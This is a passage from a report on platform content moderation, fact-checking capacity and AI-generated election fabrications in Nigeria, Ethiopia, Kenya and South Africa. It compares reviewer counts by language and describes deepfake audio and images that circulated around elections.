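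Some officials share this worry. Two working groups at the conference, one mostly regulators and the other mostly civil society groups, listed "opposition information suppression" and "platform blocking as regulatory tool" among the problems they expected around the election. A police representative said officers could not arrest someone merely because a post was false or offensive.

The two arguments concern different kinds of legal duty. A rule that made companies disclose how many Hausa reviewers they have, and how often those reviewers are wrong, would press them to improve their review capacity without giving officials any say over particular posts. The Code does roughly the opposite, giving officials a say over posts while putting little pressure on capacity. Nigeria's record with it gives little reason to believe that takedown powers lead companies to hire people who speak local languages.

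### Before the 2027 election

The rules for 2027 are spread across several agencies. The Advertising Regulatory Council vets political adverts before publication. The National Broadcasting Commission wants authority over online content, which its founding law does not explicitly give it. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a report from late November, describes a new AI division at INEC that will look for fabricated audio, fabricated video and other manipulation. NITDA's monitoring room searches public posts using AI tools and keywords. Keywords may help it follow a known rumour, but the random sample of tweets suggests they would miss most hate speech.

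Companies have also promised support. Qosim Suleiman (2026), in *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims*, reported pledges from all three in October. Microsoft's pledges have been the most specific. According to Taiwo-Obalonye (2026), in *2027*, it will use INEC's final list of candidates to restrict AI image generation of them and will send someone to a local election situation room if invited.

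*2027 elections* (Precious, 2026) reports that TikTok has trained more than 300 journalists with the Nigeria Union of Journalists. Another November article, *Nigeria* (allAfrica, 2026), says that Dubawa will make educational videos for TikTok's Election Centre and that TikTok has set up a Nigerian elections taskforce. The taskforce has cybersecurity, misinformation and integrity teams, but the article does not say which languages they cover.

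At a forum in Abuja in October, participants asked the companies how they would catch threats in local languages and in live broadcasts that start out harmless. Adewolu Adene, Google's head of government affairs for West Africa, answered that the company was working with civil society groups to improve how its software handles Nigerian languages but still lacked training data. Adene said it would be "deceitful" to claim that Google had perfected this.

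## What platforms spend on moderation, by country and language

Adene blamed Google's weakness in Nigerian languages on a lack of training data. Companies also choose how much to spend on each language, but they seldom publish the figures. Meta says it has spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the last decade, but does not break that sum down by country. KEYT reported that a Facebook spokesperson told CNN Business the company does not break out its content review data by country either. When US senator Ben Ray Luján asked which five languages American users saw most often, Facebook (2021) answered that it was "unable to provide this information at this time". Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from leaked documents and reports that European law requires.

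### Facebook's American share

In 2020 Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading information. They spent about 2.8 million of those hours, or seven-eighths, on content posted in the United States, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Business Insider summarised. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time employee, that is about 1,400 people for the United States and 200 for all other countries combined.

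The New York Times reported a similar split from the same leak. The United States received 87% of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation, although North Americans made up only about a tenth of daily users. Like the earlier figure, this one measures time, so it doesn't show how the company divided its dollars. Facebook's spokesperson objected that the numbers left out its outside fact-checking partners, most of which work in other countries. The objection is fair, but those partners probably don't close the gap. To bring the rest of the world level with the United States, partners abroad would have had to work about 2.4 million hours, the equivalent of 1,200 full-time staff.

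The American share of 87% may also have been higher than usual because the United States had a presidential election in 2020. The figure covers only hours spent on false information, so critics overstate its scope when they cite it as the American share of all moderation. Hate speech and incitement did more of the damage in Ethiopia and Myanmar, and no leaked figure seems to show how Facebook divided that work.

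### Two rankings of countries

At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted the world's countries into tiers for the coming year's elections. Platformer's *The tier list*, which draws on the documents that Frances Haugen leaked, describes them:

| Tier | Countries | Support around elections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards, and alerts to election officials |
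| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | All the rest | Review only of material that moderators escalated |

These tiers concerned elections, though people often treat them as Facebook's ranking for all moderation. The company kept a separate list of countries at risk of violence. Sissons and Isaac (2021) explain in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* that Meta revises this list every six months. It considers how central its apps are to a society, current events there, and long-term conditions such as a history of atrocities.

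Some countries ranked high on either list still lacked moderation tools. Ethiopia was in the highest risk category in 2020 but had no hate speech classifier. India was in the top election tier, yet an internal study of a nationalist network there found that much of the network's content was "never flagged or actioned" because Facebook had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers. By December 2020, an effort to place language experts had succeeded in six of the ten tier one countries and in none of the tier two countries.

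According to an internal note, part of the problem was that Facebook typically took a year to build a hate speech classifier and improve enforcement after making a country a priority. The note recommended classifiers for countries with continuing violence and rapid-response tools for those where it was temporary. Crisis Group reports that the rapid-response teams ran for a few months at most, and a source familiar with the approach warned that resources might arrive too late. Facebook began work on Amharic at about the time the war broke out, when it might already have had a classifier if it had started when it first ranked Ethiopia so high.

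In May 2019 a Facebook employee warned that the company was overspending its budget for outside reviewers and would have to cut capacity. Facebook planned to make hate speech harder to report, and to close some reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. Reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports, so the employee wanted them to spend that time looking for worse posts. Reviewing fewer user reports is sensible in English, where software can find the worse posts, but it does much more harm in languages that have no classifier, where reviewers depend on those reports.

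Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that ranking countries followed the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which companies should weigh the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. Sissons added that the UN supports only six official languages, whereas Facebook had native speakers moderating in more than 70. The UN principles are a good defence of ranking countries, but not of leaving a top-ranked country without a classifier. The language comparison is a weaker defence, because the UN does not run a service that recommends Amharic posts to millions of people.

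### What companies must publish in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report on their moderation every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports must cover moderators' linguistic expertise. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, therefore gives the number of reviewers for each official EU language. Slovenian had 13 reviewers for Slovenia's roughly 1.2 million monthly Facebook users, or about 11 per million.

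The best available African figure is still The Continent's ratio of one moderator for every 64,000 Ethiopians. If it refers to Facebook users, it comes to about 16 per million:

| Language or country | Reviewers | Facebook users | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian, 2025 | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 |
| Ethiopia, all languages, 2021 | not published | not published | 16 |
| Slovenian, 2025 | 13 | 1.2 million | 11 |
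| Burmese, November 2018 | 99 | 18 million | 6 |
| Danish, 2025 | 23 | 4.4 million | 5 |
| Latvian, 2025 | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 |

On these numbers, Ethiopia had more moderators per user than Slovenia, which most critics of Meta would not expect. But the Ethiopian ratio is doubtful, because it implies enough moderators to fill most of the Nairobi office.

The European figures also need care. Meta counts reviewers for Facebook and Instagram together, while the user numbers are for Facebook alone, so the real ratios of reviewers to users are lower. The calculation also treats everyone in Slovenia as a Slovenian speaker and ignores Slovenian speakers elsewhere. User counts can be badly wrong too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), an audit of the reports for the second half of 2025, found that YouTube reported 47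 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Facebook was not among the platforms with such outliers.

Comparing whole teams is probably more informative. In 2025 Meta had 198 reviewers for Bulgarian, Croatian, Slovak and Slovenian combined, covering four countries with 11.3 million Facebook users. The Nairobi office, which moderated Facebook for all of sub-Saharan Africa, was about the same size in 2022. Reviewers elsewhere presumably handled many African posts in English and French, and the European teams also cover Instagram. Even so, the Nairobi team covered African languages for many more people, some of them in countries at war.

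Even with the law in place, some European languages have no dedicated moderation team. Meta reported one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to either language in 2024.

Platforms publish nothing comparable for Africa. Chala found that Meta, TikTok and X do not disclose how many people review Ethiopian content or which languages those reviewers know. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists reports that the company publishes under the laws of the EU, India, Brazil, South Korea, Türkiye and others, but none for an African country.

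### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

Meta and TikTok both have fewer moderators in Europe than they used to. Meta's count fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, Social Media Today found. TikTok's fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although it added 64 in the most recent six months. Of the 104 million uploads TikTok removed in that half-year, software took down 94.1% without human review, according to Social Media Today.

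Meta's total is a poor guide to how many people work on European posts. In the 2025 report, about 5,200 of 7,900 reviewers worked in Spanish or Portuguese. Meta says its teams in those languages cover posts from around the world, so many of these reviewers may spend most of their time on posts from Latin America. A cut in the "European" total could therefore mainly affect users in Brazil or Mexico.

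Neither Meta nor TikTok has published before-and-after counts of its reviewers, so it is unknown whether Hausa or Amharic teams shrank at the same time. The visible change for African languages is Meta's move out of Nairobi. A company replacing reviewers with software has the same reason to do it in Africa as in Europe, and fewer people in Africa would notice.

### Why the spending is so uneven

Advertisers pay far more to reach an American than an Ethiopian, so revenue is the obvious explanation, and it fits the American share of hours. It fits other evidence less well. India and Brazil were in the top election tier, and Denmark, where users are surely worth more to advertisers than in Croatia, had about a fifth as many reviewers per user. (Croatian reviewers can also read most Serbian and Bosnian posts, which may explain part of that difference.)

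Meta can afford the reviewers. Its $30 billion over ten years averages $3 billion a year, more than 5,000 times the roughly $560,000 in wages for people to read the highest-scored Nigerian tweets. Facebook would need a larger team than Twitter, but even ten times that wage bill would be less than 0.2% of Meta's $3 billion yearly average.

Legal pressure largely explains what platforms disclose. After its report for the second half of 2021, Twitter, later X, published no global transparency report until September 2024. Yet the Commission's list includes X reports for the EU from November 2023 and April 2024, during that gap. X filed nothing in Nigeria for 2024, and nobody seems to have punished it for that. Meta behaves similarly. The Oversight Board asked it to break down account restrictions by region and country. Meta replied that its EU reports now do this for member states, and marked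 the recommendation complete. It also reports on its moderators' language skills for Türkiye, where a law requires it to publish removal requests.

Laws that require disclosure do less for staffing. The European law was in force when Latvian had only three reviewers and when both companies made their cuts. Published figures let a Latvian regulator ask why there are so few, which a Nigerian regulator can't do for Igbo, but disclosure still leaves it to the regulator to raise the question.

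Scarce data makes it hard to build classifiers, but it does not explain a shortage of reviewers, because someone who reads Igbo can review posts without a dataset. Hiring and protecting reviewers is harder than companies' critics sometimes acknowledge, as the trauma claims, resignations and visa problems in Nairobi show. But companies can hire quickly. Sissons and Isaac wrote that in 2021 alone Meta had hired moderators in 12 new languages, including Kirundi, Tswana and Kinyarwanda.

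The timing of such hiring suggests another explanation, that companies spend after a crisis has drawn attention. Crisis Group reports that Facebook operated in more than 110 languages, moderated 70 of them, and usually added new ones under crisis conditions. Burmese, Amharic and Tigrinya all gained reviewers this way. Igbo, which still had no ordinary reviewers in 2024, has never been at the centre of a scandal as large as Myanmar's. Crises explain this record better than revenue alone, though the two are connected, because a company loses less money by ignoring a small market until the neglect becomes a public embarrassment.

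### What headcount leaves out

Companies argue that counting reviewers by language is misleading. Meta's 2025 report describes about 4,600 "language agnostic" reviewers worldwide, who judge content that needs no translation, such as nudity. Its global teams can also move to a country in a crisis. The Slovenian figure excludes all of these people, as a Hausa figure would. The number of speakers also overstates the need for reviewers where people write in another language online. Only 1% of the Nigerian tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' collection were in Hausa, so a fairly small team might cover them.

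This is reasonable as far as it goes, but language-agnostic reviewers also get posts in languages such as Igbo, where the words do matter.

Meta's figures on automation show which work still needs people. They cover ordinary Facebook posts that the company removed in the EU in the first half of 2025:

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
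| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |
| All violations | 23.8 million | 81% |

The total of 81% gives the companies' case less support than it appears to, because nearly half of the removals were spam. Even in Europe, where the languages have better software than Amharic or Hausa, people made about nine in ten removals for violence and incitement, the kind of post that matters most in a civil war. Software helped by flagging some of those posts for reviewers, but it couldn't replace the reviewers.

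Error rates might be a better measure than headcount, but the one Meta publishes is hard to interpret. It is the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed. The rate was 5.9% for Slovenian and 20.6% for Spanish, even though Spanish had more than 200 times as many reviewers. The software may be better in Slovenian, or fewer Slovenians may appeal. Meta doesn't publish this rate for African languages.

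The balance between human and automated moderation may have changed since early 2025. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement. If these systems can judge incitement in Tigrinya as well as a fluent reviewer, having only a small Tigrinya team would matter much less.

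## Fact-checkers in African countries

Facebook defended the share of its misinformation work devoted to the United States by pointing to its outside fact-checking partners in other countries. Fact-checkers test claims against evidence and publish their findings, which is a different job from reviewing posts.

Before Nigeria's election of 16 January 2027, a fake newspaper front page claimed that President Bola Tinubu had promised petrol at 200 naira a litre if re-elected. Petrol had cost about that much until Tinubu ended a subsidy in 2023, and the price then rose above 1,000 naira. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation based in Johannesburg, found no evidence that the newspaper existed or that Tinubu had made the promise, according to allAfrica's *Fabricated Newspaper Front Page Falsely Claims Nigerian President Bola Tinubu Promised Petrol* (2026).

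A reviewer with 50 seconds per post can't do that kind of research, and Meta's rules may not require it. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* explains that the company removes false claims only if they are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Fact-checkers can also look beyond the platform. Nieman Reports writes that Kemi Busari of Nigeria's Dubawa investigated a quack doctor with a large distribution business.

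But fact-checkers can do little about hateful posts that make no factual claim. "Clean the cockroaches", from the Tigray war, is neither true nor false. The posts about Meareg Amare did claim that he funded militants, which a fact-checker could have investigated. But the most dangerous part was his address, and no correction would have made that safe to publish, so somebody at Facebook needed to take the posts down.

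### How many fact-checkers there are

In late 2021 Facebook had two fact-checking partners in Ethiopia, AFP and PesaCheck. Together they had five people checking posts for about seven million Facebook users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*. The article calls the five "content moderators", which is misleading because Facebook also had reviewers in Nairobi. Ethiopia had other fact-checkers, such as HaqCheck in Addis Ababa, but the five people at Facebook's partners could investigate only a tiny share of the rumours in a civil war.

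Nigeria has more fact-checking organisations. allAfrica's *The State of Fact-Checking in West Africa* (2026) reports that the Media Foundation for West Africa counted 44 in the region, including six based in Nigeria and five in Ghana. In a worldwide survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees. If each of the six Nigerian organisations had ten, the country would have one fact-checker for every 2.5 million internet users. International groups such as AFP and Africa Check add more fact-checkers, but probably not enough to change this ratio much.

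Africa Check and PesaCheck both operate in Kenya, and some newsrooms there are hiring specialists to train their journalists. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, PesaCheck also works in other countries through the African Fact-Checking Alliance, which relies on local experts and helps small newsrooms set up their own fact-checking desks.

One advantage of fact-checking over moderation is that a small team can publish the same result in several languages, as Cable Check does in Nigeria. Translating a finished check is fairly easy, but finding the claim is harder because somebody has to follow what people are saying in Hausa. No public count of checks by language seems to exist, so it is hard to tell how many started with a claim in an African language.

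### How Meta's partner programme works

In 2016, Meta began paying outside organisations to check posts. Its software flags posts that may be misleading and sends them to one of these partners, as GZERO Media's *Meta kills fact-checking operation* describes. The partner researches and rates the claim. Meta can then label the post and show it to fewer people, but the partner cannot delete posts.

If the software cannot recognise a checkable claim in Amharic, the fact-checking partner has to find it another way. James Okong'o interviewed an Ethiopian journalist who had monitored Facebook's tool since 2021 (Poynter, 2025). The journalist said that in Amharic and Afan Oromo the tool mostly surfaced rumours or posts too vague to check, and rarely anything about the country's conflicts. This is one person's account, but Okong'o writes that when he worked at AFP, his team raised the problem with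 Meta for more than three years without real progress. An East African fact-checker told him that she regularly searches Facebook groups and X herself for harmful posts in Swahili.

A partner's rating is therefore more useful in English, where the platform's software can find the posts that matter and send them to fact-checkers. In Amharic, even a good fact-checker may spend much of the day searching for such posts.

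The programme also creates a conflict of interest, since Meta pays people to judge posts on its own services. Meta has not disclosed the financial details, according to TechCabal's *Meta’s fact-checking pivot may fuel disinformation and threaten hundreds of jobs* (2025). The arrangement may also affect what fact-checkers see. In the network's survey, 78% named Meta's platforms among the main sources of false content they dealt with, compared with 59% for TikTok. More than half of them were in Meta's programme, which may explain some of the difference, since Meta pays them to look there.

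### What happened to the money

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 fact-checking projects taking part worldwide at the time, about a third of all active ones. African organisations looked especially exposed. Dawn reported that Laurent Bigot, who vets applicants for the International Fact-Checking Network, named Africa Check as an organisation whose business model depended more or less on Facebook. Busari said that Dubawa, a partner since 2019, would have to cut staff if Meta left as abruptly as it had in the United States, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Meta's fact-checking partners undaunted*.

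Meta has not so far ended its fact-checking programme outside the United States. Many partners had contracts for 2025, and the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) predicted that Meta would phase out the programme everywhere by 2026. Instead, Meta renewed contracts outside the United States for 2026 but paid less, according to media reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

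The network's surveys show how much changed in a year:

| Worldwide survey | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organisations in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

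The average revenue shares for all eleven sources in 2025 add up to 128%, which is impossible if each average covers every organisation. Each average probably leaves out organisations that received nothing from that source, so Meta's share of the whole field's income is likely to be lower than 34%. The fall from the previous year is still large. The survey covers 71 countries and does not give separate figures for Africa, where dependence on Meta may be higher.

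Grants did not make up for the loss. Their average share barely changed, but 45% of organisations reported lower revenue, so for many it was a similar share of a smaller budget. The network attributes part of the financial strain to the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, which reduced spending on media in Africa and elsewhere. The Media Foundation found that many organisations in West Africa depend on short-term donor money that arrives for elections, and that their work often declines afterwards.

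Most organisations have survived anyway. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide in June, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. Africa lost only a handful in 2025 and gained new ones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan. But this count misses staff cuts, because an organisation that goes from ten people to four is still one project.

The next deadline is close. Contracts for 2026 presumably run out at the end of December, about two weeks before Nigeria votes.

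### Could Community Notes replace them?

In the United States, Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, short comments that users write to add context to a post. Meta publishes a note only if enough other users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In September 2026 the company began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checking there. The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep both fact-checking and notes, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports.

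Community notes and fact-checks mostly cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3% of the Instagram posts AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 carried a note. On X, which has run such a system for longer, the figure was 20.5%. Meta replied that notes appear on twice as many American posts per day as fact-checks used to, and that its system is still new. Both sides may be right, since users may write plenty of notes but not about the claims that professional fact-checkers think matter most.

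Notes are unlikely to work better in Ethiopia. They need many active contributors in each language, and the Board advised Meta in March 2026 to delay them where it cannot handle the mix of languages. It also advised against introducing them in countries with continuing conflict, a history of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access, all of which Ethiopia has had. X's system also measures disagreement along a single axis, and the Board assumed that Meta's is similar. That might suit a country with two main parties, but in Ethiopia a note attacking Tigrayans could win support from Amhara and Oromo users who disagree about almost everything else.

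The case is less clear for Kenya and Nigeria, which have livelier media and civil society. Notes could add to fact-checking there, since volunteers may notice a local rumour sooner than a small office in Lagos or Nairobi does. Meta has agreed to follow only part of the Board's advice on weighing such risks.

### AI tools

Fact-checkers have taken up AI quickly. In the network's survey, 53% had built AI tools into their work in 2025, and only 5% used none, down from 20% a year earlier. They used the tools mostly for research, and 56% used them for translation. Poor support for languages other than English drew complaints from 37%.

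*Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) reports that Dubawa has developed its own tools for journalists and the public, aimed especially at news about Africa. Such tools could help most with the search problem that Okong'o describes. A program that monitors many spoken Hausa conversations and picks out repeated claims would save a small team far more time than one that edits its English. But there seem to be no published results on how accurately any fact-checking tool does this in Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. The survey counts the organisations that use AI but doesn't measure how often it misleads them.

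Translation can also introduce errors. If the software turns a quotation into an assertion, a fact-checker who reads only the English instead of the original may miss the error and debunk a claim nobody made.

### Do corrections reach people?

Some evidence suggests that people share fewer falsehoods when something makes them stop and think. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya and Nigeria in which prompting people to consider accuracy reduced their intention to share false claims about COVID-19. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since the experiment measured intentions, and a prompt does not correct a particular claim. The big advantage of a prompt is that nobody has to investigate the claim first.

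Corrections have to reach the people who heard the falsehood, and many Africans get their news from sources where Meta can't attach a label. *Africa’s dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation* (Ohamadike, 2026) cites Afrobarometer's survey of nearly 51,000 people in 38 countries. Radio reaches 59% of people at least a few times a week, television 53% and social media 50%. Radio is also the main news source for rural people, women and those without formal education.

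Limited internet access slows false claims as well as corrections, so being offline offers some protection. But false claims also spread through community radio, a route that corrections lack. Ohamadike describes how listeners send audio clips to stations over WhatsApp, and how presenters sometimes broadcast them without checking. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read or hear them, so Meta cannot label a voice note the way it labels a Facebook post. By the time a fact-checker hears the clip, it may already have aired. In Goma, in eastern Congo, people mainly share news in WhatsApp groups and at markets, according to D+C's *Six key takeaways from the Africa Facts Summit 2026* (2026).

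Fact-checkers have tried several ways around this. One Kenyan organisation lets people send in viral photos and memes for checking, which lets it see content from private groups that it would otherwise miss. In the network's survey, 28% of organisations said they started or expanded WhatsApp channels in 2025. But people who follow these channels are probably already more careful than average, and those who most need the correction may never see it.

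Others travel to villages. In Ghana, the Caravan of Hope campaign uses theatre, role play and videos in local languages, and works with village chiefs because residents trust people they know. It reached about 3,000 people in five districts, according to allAfrica's *Quand des gouvernements instrumentalisent la chasse aux fake news* (2026). This approach is sensible but slow, and it would be hard to repeat across a country in the week before an election. Working with radio stations looks more promising, because a presenter who checks a clip before playing it can keep a false one from reaching the whole audience.

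Many fact-checkers now also try "prebunking", or warning people about common tricks in advance. It suits African elections because the same stories return every few years, such as the claim that officials rigged a vote before it took place. But Dani Madrid-Morales, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, warns that media education can leave people cynical about all news, including reliable news.

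### When governments claim to check facts

Political pressure limits what fact-checkers can investigate. *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (allAfrica, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 fact-checkers in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The Cameroonians said they mostly avoided politics out of fear and checked stories about road accidents or footballers instead. The Kenyans saw holding leaders to account as part of their job, but described harassment and officials who ignored their questions. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common such self-censorship is, though Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found fact-checkers in Ethiopia and Mali also moved away from political claims.

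A count of fact-checking organisations overstates capacity in repressive countries, because it includes organisations that may check only celebrity rumours and not, for example, a false accusation by the army.

Some governments, including Ethiopia's, have presented their own propaganda as fact-checking. The tactic works because independent fact-checkers have earned a good reputation. An official who calls a report of a massacre "fake news" sounds partisan, but the same denial presented as a fact-check looks like the result of an investigation. AI could make this easier by copying the layout and tone of a real fact-check.

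A platform that accepted such verdicts would label accurate reports as false on behalf of one side in a war. The International Fact-Checking Network offers some protection, because its members must disclose who owns and funds them and document each check so that others can repeat it. Its latest survey included a category for government-affiliated organisations, and no respondent chose it. These rules help a platform decide which fact-checkers to pay, but they are much less help to someone who receives a screenshot of an official "fact-check" on WhatsApp with no link to the evidence.

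Kenya's Media Council supports independent fact-checking, but critics say officials could also use the country's laws against false information to punish unwelcome opinions. Madrid-Morales wants independent bodies to oversee such laws. Without that oversight, fact-checkers who contradict the government may have to prove to officials that they are right.

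## AI-made fabrications in African elections

Before an election, fact-checkers in African countries spend much of their time on real footage that somebody has edited or falsely captioned. Ahead of Tanzania's vote in October 2025, a Facebook video appeared to show the opposition politician John Heche criticising Freeman Mbowe, a fellow leader of his party. Poynter reported that Heche was praising Mbowe in the original clip. Ordinary editing software is enough to make this kind of change.

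Synthetic media, by contrast, are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A synthetic recording of a real person is usually called a deepfake, but people use the word loosely. An East African fact-checker, for example, told Poynter about "deepfakes" in Tanzania that were genuine videos with false Swahili text added. The difference matters because a rule requiring labels on AI-made content would not cover the Heche clip. It also matters to fact-checkers, who can often expose an edited clip by finding the original but cannot do this for a voice note made entirely with cloning software, because no original exists.

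### Two recordings from Nigeria's 2023 election

On 24 February 2023, the day before Nigeria's presidential election, a recording began to spread on social media. In it, voices like those of the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar, his running mate and a state governor seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the electoral commission, INEC. CDD Fact Check, in *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections*, concluded that the recording was doctored. Atiku blamed his opponents, according to Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives*.

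Hannah Ajakaiye, a Nigerian fact-checker, called the recording a deepfake in an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology. "Doctored" is vaguer, since it could also mean that someone had rearranged real speech. Ajakaiye thought the recording had affected people's perceptions, judging by how widely it spread. But people share things they don't believe, and nobody has shown that it changed votes. The timing probably mattered more than the technique, because fact-checkers had less than a day to investigate before polling began.

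After the vote, the news site Peoples Gazette published what it said was a recording of a phone call between Peter Obi, another opposition candidate, and David Oyedepo, the founder of a large church. Obi called the recording fake and threatened to sue. ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reports that some Nigerians suspected voice-cloning software. Others asked why the recording started before Oyedepo answered, and why the voice named the wrong town as Obi's polling place.

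The Foundation for Investigative Journalism tested the recording on 1 April with a detection tool called Deepware and found no sign of AI or editing, according to a column in Peoples Gazette, which had a stake in the result. ICIR noted doubts about the tool, and a negative result is weak evidence anyway because detectors may miss the newest voice-cloning software. The newspaper stood by the recording but suspended the reporter over his conduct online. Obi never sued. According to Peoples Gazette, a spokesman said in September 2025 that Obi had only meant to threaten to sue, and that avoiding years in court was not an admission of guilt.

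Whether or not the recording was real, AI had made it easier to deny. Akintunde Babatunde, who heads a Nigerian journalism centre, considers this the deeper danger. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), he cites a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed that the clips were manipulated. A false denial like this requires no software and works as well in Hausa as in English. It is easier to disprove when many people filmed the event, as often happens at a rally, than when there is only one recording of a phone call.

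Ajakaiye also described deepfake videos in which Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump endorsed Obi. Their makers did not need software that could generate speech in a Nigerian language, because the supposed speakers were American celebrities. Reuters debunked a conventionally edited video that seemed to show another candidate, Bola Tinubu, giving an incoherent answer at Chatham House, a London think tank.

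### Before the votes in Nigeria and Kenya

Nigeria's next election is on 16 January 2027, and fabrications of two of the main candidates from 2023, Tinubu and Obi, are already circulating. In May 2026 the online commentator VeryDarkMan shared AI-made audio of Tinubu, now president, and the presidency threatened legal action, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026). Another fabrication showed Obi talking about the leadership of Burkina Faso. TheCable reported that Dubawa's fact-checkers found somebody had laid manipulated audio over real footage of Obi discussing Nigerian affairs. Analysts noticed that his lips did not quite match the words, but people who received the same audio as a WhatsApp voice note would not have that clue.

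Lois Ugbede, an editor at Dubawa, told Deutsche Welle that AI-driven disinformation was becoming common and that parties were using images of inflated crowds to look popular. A picture of a crowd contains no speech, so how well the software handles Yoruba doesn't matter.

INEC is investigating its preliminary voter register, which reportedly contains many photographs that look AI-generated, along with duplicate names and dead people. Duplicates and dead people can get onto a register without AI. Suspicious photographs do not show that anyone cast a fraudulent vote, but they give whoever loses a reason to reject the result.

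Nigerian media groups are particularly worried about fabricated results, according to allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026). A fake result sheet would do the most harm between the close of polls and the official announcement, when people have nothing official to check it against. The best protection may be to publish the real result sheets quickly, as Kenya did in 2022.

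Kenya votes in August 2027. Its electoral commission says false information has been "relentless" despite 32 successful by-elections (Kimaiyo, *IEBC warns misinformation and disinformation could undermine 2027 polls*). The complaint covers all kinds of false information, so it is not evidence of a wave of deepfakes.

### South Africa's local elections

South Africans elected local governments on 4 November 2026. On 26 October, Renaldo Gouws, a former member of parliament, posted an image of President Cyril Ramaphosa leaning out of a car and throwing banknotes to people by the road, and used it as the thumbnail of a YouTube video. The video contained no such scene, only a convoy of official cars and a real news clip in which Ramaphosa paid an elderly woman about $120 for knitted jerseys.

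Africa Check concluded that the image appeared to be fabricated. The banknotes and some of the hands were oddly shaped, and a detection tool indicated a high probability that AI had been used. By then, people were sharing the image on Facebook without a disclaimer. allAfrica's *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026) carried the finding on 5 November, a day after the vote, though Africa Check may have published it earlier on its own site. The image's added effect would be hard to measure, because some users were already citing the real jersey clip as proof that Ramaphosa was buying votes.

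South Africa had prepared for such fabrications with a code, issued in September, that requires parties and candidates to label AI-made content and to correct false information within 36 hours of learning of it, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). According to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026), the code also covers people acting on a party's behalf, but it does not cover ordinary users who share a fake. The 36-hour limit is also too long for a case like the Atiku recording, which appeared the day before the vote.

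The electoral commission also made an agreement with Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok that gave it direct access to the companies. X was not part of it. In election week the commission's reporting service, Real411, logged 34 complaints about false information, incitement, hate speech and harassment, according to ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026). The article's percentages work out to 20 complaints about X, eight about TikTok and three each about Facebook and WhatsApp. X users may report more, and 34 is a small number, but the agreement still had a clear gap because it did not cover the platform with the most complaints.

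### How much of it is AI?

South Africa counts complaints more openly than most countries, but its totals don't show how many involved AI. *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints* (Patel, 2026) reports that the commission had received more than 700 complaints by 20 October, many of them about misused photographs or AI-generated content. "Many" could mean a tenth or a half, and it includes misused photographs, which don't necessarily involve AI.

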